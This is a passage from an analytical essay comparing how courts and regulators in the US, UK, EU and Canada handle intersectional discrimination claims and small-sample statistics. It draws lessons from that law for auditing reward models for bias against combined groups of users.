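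The selection of cases could bias the figures in either direction. Between 80% and 90% of employment discrimination cases filed in federal court end without a published opinion. If employers settle strong combined claims to avoid an unfavorable precedent, the published ones will be unusually weak and the figures will overstate the disadvantage. The figures will understate it if lawyers think such claims are hard to prove and accept only the best of them. Regression can adjust for what an opinion records, such as the plaintiff's sex or the type of job, but opinions are a poor record of how strong the evidence was because judges write them after deciding who should win.

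*Lam's Legacy* avoids part of this problem by looking at how judges reason. It reviews thirty years of decisions in the Ninth Circuit, where Lam is binding, and concludes that courts there have done little to develop the doctrine and often disregard it by separating race from sex. Separating them is a legal error under Lam, whether the plaintiff's case is strong or weak. The review doesn't show how many plaintiffs would have won under the correct approach. Some would still have lost for lack of evidence, as Jefferies did when her case went back to the trial court.

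### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Legislatures can settle the question directly. Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits less favorable treatment because of a combination of two protected characteristics, and a claimant need not prove discrimination on either one alone. Like Judge v. Marsh, it allows no more than two characteristics to be combined. It covers seven, including age, disability, race and sex, which makes 21 possible pairs. But Parliament left it to ministers to bring the section into force, and in 2011 the government decided not to, citing the cost to business. It was still not in force in 2025, when a new government asked for evidence on strengthening protection against combined discrimination. Without it, claimants have to base their claims on single characteristics. In Bahl v Law Society (2004), the Court of Appeal faulted a tribunal for failing to make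 separate findings on the race and sex of an Asian woman.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a result much like Wangelin's in Parris v Trinity College Dublin (2016). A pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris turned 60 in 2006, but Irish law did not recognize his partnership with a man until 2011. Only gay members above a certain age had no way to qualify, because older heterosexual members could have married in time and younger gay members could still enter a partnership before 60.

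The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age. It then held that the two combined can't amount to discrimination when neither ground does so alone. That rule excludes cases in which the harm comes entirely from the interaction between the two grounds. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had recommended the opposite conclusion.

The EU has since recognized some combinations in legislation. Its 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, defines pay discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. This would not have covered Parris's claim, which combined age and sexual orientation. The definition also does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A woman from an ethnic minority may therefore have a valid equal pay claim but be unable to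 prove it with her employer's own figures.

Canada's wording is the broadest. Since 1998, the Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers federal bodies and federally regulated industries such as banking, has recognized discrimination based on one or more grounds or on "the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". The Act doesn't limit combinations to two grounds or require any single ground to be enough. Canadian law has accepted the open-ended list that Wangelin feared, although each claimant still has to prove the effect.

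### How far the comparison with audits goes

The clearest lesson for auditors is that testing one category at a time can miss a problem in a combined group. In DeGraffenreid, Parris and the trial court's decision in Lam, judges inferred from results for larger groups that a combined group had no valid complaint. That inference fails for the same arithmetical reason whether the results come from a hiring record or from a million preference pairs.

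Courts and auditors both worry about endless combinations, and both respond by limiting the number of attributes or requiring more evidence. But courts have to do little searching, because a plaintiff has already named the combination that applies to her. An auditor has no plaintiff and may have to test hundreds of groups or look for ones that nobody has named. A user's complaint could help in the same way by giving the auditor one group to test with new data.

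Discrimination cases and reward model audits differ most in what has to be proved. In many discrimination cases, the court asks what motive an employer had for rejecting one particular person. A single remark, such as the one about not wanting a woman as director, can be enough to send a case to trial without any statistics. A reward model has no motive, and an auditor estimates how often it is wrong about a group. An error rate of 45% for women over 65 doesn't show that the model misjudged any particular woman, and one woman's bad experience is weak evidence of the rate.

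Claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others, are closer to audits because they rely on rates and don't require proof of intent. Moore's claim was of this kind and failed largely for lack of numbers. Even in these cases, a court must eventually decide whether the employer is liable, while an auditor can report an estimate with a wide interval and recommend collecting more data.

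A court has to infer what an employer would have done if an applicant had been white or male, but an auditor can test a reward model directly with matched prompts that differ only in the user's stated race or sex.

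## How legal proof and bias-audit rules treat small numbers

Moore lost her promotion case largely because her evidence included too few Black women, but Title VII sets no minimum number of people for a statistical claim. Judges have borrowed a rule of thumb from statistics, while regulators have written rules about selection rates and minimum group sizes.

### Two or three standard deviations

In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a Texas county chose its grand jurors. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations in that number, is

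√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations. Lawyers still use the guide from a footnote to the opinion, that in large samples a gap "greater than two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

Without any bias, chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time and more than three about 0.3% of the time, so the guide allows thresholds of very different strictness. Lower courts have mostly settled on a threshold near two. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988), four justices said the Court had never made any particular number decisive in employment cases.

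The choice of comparison can matter more than the threshold. *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided three months after *Castaneda*, concerned a district near St. Louis that had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the labor market if it included the city of St. Louis, and 5.7% if it didn't. By the *Castaneda* formula, the shortfall is 6.5 standard deviations with the city included and 1.7 without it. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which market was right. An auditor makes a similar choice when deciding whether to compare a reward model's error rate for older women with its rate for all users or for older men.

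### None of eight applicants

Suppose an employer hires 30% of its other applicants but none of the eight Black women who apply. If each of them had the same 30% chance, the probability that all eight would be rejected is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. The expected number of hires is 2.4, which is 1.85 standard deviations above zero. Even rejecting every member of the group therefore falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A two-sided test, which also counts results in the group's favor that are at least as unlikely, gives a probability of 12%.

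| Applicants, none hired | Probability without bias | Standard deviations below expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.07 |
| 21 | 0.06% | 3.00 |

Courts have often refused to rely on statistics from very small groups. In *Mayor of Philadelphia v. Educational Equality League* (1974), the Supreme Court endorsed a trial judge's doubts about percentages from a panel of 13 people. In *Morita v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (1976), the Ninth Circuit disregarded figures from only eight people. Larger groups can still give borderline results. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), the Fifth Circuit expected 27 Black jurors among 192 and found 17, a gap of two standard deviations.

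The eight rejections are still evidence, though. An employer who excludes all Black women would always reject all eight, and an unbiased one would do so 5.8% of the time, so the result is about 17 times as likely under total exclusion. If one employer in 100 excludes Black women and the rest are unbiased, the rejections raise the probability of exclusion from 1% to about 15%. If a manager's remark had already raised that probability to 50%, the rejections would raise it to about 95%. Small samples are therefore much more useful alongside other evidence than alone.

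Judges sometimes give special weight to the complete absence of a group. In the Teamsters case, also from 1977, the Supreme Court wrote of "the inexorable zero" when it rejected a trucking company's complaints about the statistics. But that company employed more than 1,800 long-distance drivers, so chance could not explain why some of its terminals had no Black drivers, whereas it might explain a zero among eight applicants.

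Covering more time can also strengthen weak figures. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the Fourth Circuit to focus on the grand jury of 1977, the year he was indicted. The court refused because Castaneda requires proof of underrepresentation "over a significant period of time". In the hiring example, if the employer rejects another eight Black women the next year, the probability falls to 0.3% and the gap rises to 2.6 standard deviations.

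### The four-fifths rule

The federal agencies that enforce employment law wanted a simpler screen than a significance test. Their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply to hiring tests, interviews and other ways of choosing workers, include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group rate. In an example from the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 85%, 80% and 75%, so only the American Indian rate falls below the 80% threshold.

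A ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose the highest group's rate is reliably 30% and another group's true rate is also 30%. The rule flags the second group if its observed rate is below 24%, which happens by chance about 38% of the time with ten applicants and 8% of the time with 100.

The guidelines deal with this through exceptions, which remain in the EEOC's 2024 text. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no data and employs fewer members of a group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

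The 1979 answers add a practical check of whether changing one hire would reverse the difference. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), so the ratio is 75%, which is below four-fifths. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies say they generally won't act on a difference that small a change could reverse. The difference in the case of the eight rejections is harder to reverse. If there were 100 other applicants, three hires would have to change before the group had the higher rate.

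The four-fifths rule works poorly for reward models. If a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly for users in general, its accuracy for a group would have to fall below 60% to violate the rule. With a 35% error rate for the group, the rate the auditor in the earlier worked example was trying to detect, the model would pass with a ratio of 65/75, or 87%. If the auditor compared error rates instead, the ratio would be 25/35, or 71%, and the same model would fail.

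### The 2% floor and combined groups

The guidelines call for yearly checks only on groups that make up at least 2% of the labor force in the area or of the relevant workforce. For hiring, the 1979 answers add groups that make up more than 2% of applicants. Employers still have to keep records on smaller groups.

This floor is a percentage, so it is a poor guide to how noisy a group's results are. A 2% floor is one person among 50 applicants but 1,000 among 50,000, which is easily enough for a reliable estimate. In the datasets described earlier, it would be about 72 people in Community Alignment, 28 in PRISM and two in DICES-350.

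The 1979 answers tell employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with each other, but say there is "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups" that combine race and sex, such as Black women. The agencies reason that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But they add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination, which would cover a case like DeGraffenreid.

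Their reasoning can fail even when the effects of race and sex simply add up. Suppose the four groups below are equally large:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Black | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| All races | 46% | 38% | 42% |

Women's rate is 83% of men's, and Black people's rate is 83% of white people's, so the employer passes both comparisons. But Black women's rate is 68% of white men's. The guidelines also don't cover duties under the age and disability discrimination laws, so they would not prompt an employer to check the rates of older women or disabled women as groups.

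### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires figures for combined groups. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted implementing rules in April 2023 and began enforcing them that July.

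Auditors calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median. They do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, but not for age or disability. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, there are 14 combined groups.

An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then include a justification for the omission, the category's number of applicants, and its selection or scoring rate. Publishing these figures is better than leaving the category out entirely, because a reader can combine them across several audits. But this does little to protect privacy. If the category contains one applicant and the selection rate is 0%, the summary reveals that this person was not selected.

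If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the rules let the auditor use test data, with an explanation. An employer can also rely on an audit that uses several employers' data if the employer contributed its own or has never used the tool. But the rules don't define a statistically significant audit, require confidence intervals or set a minimum ratio, which makes low ratios hard to interpret. If all 14 groups have 20 applicants and a true selection rate of 30%, the observed rates will typically run from about 13% to 47%. The lowest ratio would then be around 0.3, even though the tool treats every group alike.

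### The federal retreat and what remains

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules that summer. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Justice Department's argument is about how employers might respond to unequal rates, and is not a reason to doubt the measurements.

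The EEOC is likely to rescind the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines next. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to do so in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the plan as under White House review. As of early December 2026, the rescission did not appear to be final. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that a separate proposal covers the record-keeping rules and that existing requirements stay in force until new rules take effect.

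Another EEOC proposal from July 2026 would end the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by job, race and sex. Those reports list Black women separately, so losing that data could matter more for combined groups than losing the four-fifths rule.

Title VII itself has not changed. Its text has expressly allowed disparate-impact claims since 1991, and private plaintiffs can still bring them. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the statute's basic question, whether a tool measures what the job requires, also suits software. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, considers existing civil rights law one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions.

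States can also enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases. Neither state's rules set a minimum sample size for groups defined by combined attributes.

None of these rules covers a reward model used to train a general-purpose chatbot, because they apply to decisions about workers. Local Law 144 would cover a reward model only if an employer used its scores to choose among candidates in the city. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing data, including any methods for detecting identifiable biases, with exemptions for some open models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent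 discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity and other attributes when they choose data and design models. Neither requires developers to measure a reward model's error rate for separate groups of users, and no rule in force in December 2026 appears to do so.

### Whether to set a minimum group size

The best argument for a minimum group size is that selection rates in tiny groups are unreliable. Under the American rules, one such rate can distort every group's result, because each ratio uses the highest rate as its denominator. If an employer selects two of three applicants from one category and 30% from each of the others, all the other categories get a ratio of 45%. Comparing each group with all other applicants would remove most of this distortion without excluding anyone.

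Privacy and cost are also reasons to set a minimum group size. By the earlier estimates, finding and paying 66 people from a group with a 0.2% share costs about £4,000. Testing 100 such groups would cost about £400,000 unless the same screening could be used for several groups.

The objection to a 2% floor is that the smallest groups would never be examined, however badly the model performed for them. Together, these groups can also make up most of the population. Dividing PRISM by five attributes produced 360 combinations with an average share of 0.28%. If they were all the same size, the floor would exclude every participant.

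A floor can instead limit an auditor's conclusions but not the measurements. For the eight rejected applicants, the exact 95% interval for the selection rate runs from 0% to 37%, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and total exclusion. A reader could not learn this from a blank cell. If the figures would expose individuals, the auditor can share them in confidence and publish only that the group needs more data.

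If an auditor needs a cutoff for drawing conclusions, the number of independent judgments is a better basis than the group's share. A group with a 0.2% share would then qualify once enough of its members had taken part, and pooling several years of data would help it reach the cutoff. For employers, though, pooling years of fair hiring with recent data can hide a bias that began when a new manager arrived. Reward model auditors can partly avoid this problem by running the current model on stored preference pairs from earlier years, if those pairs aren't out of date.
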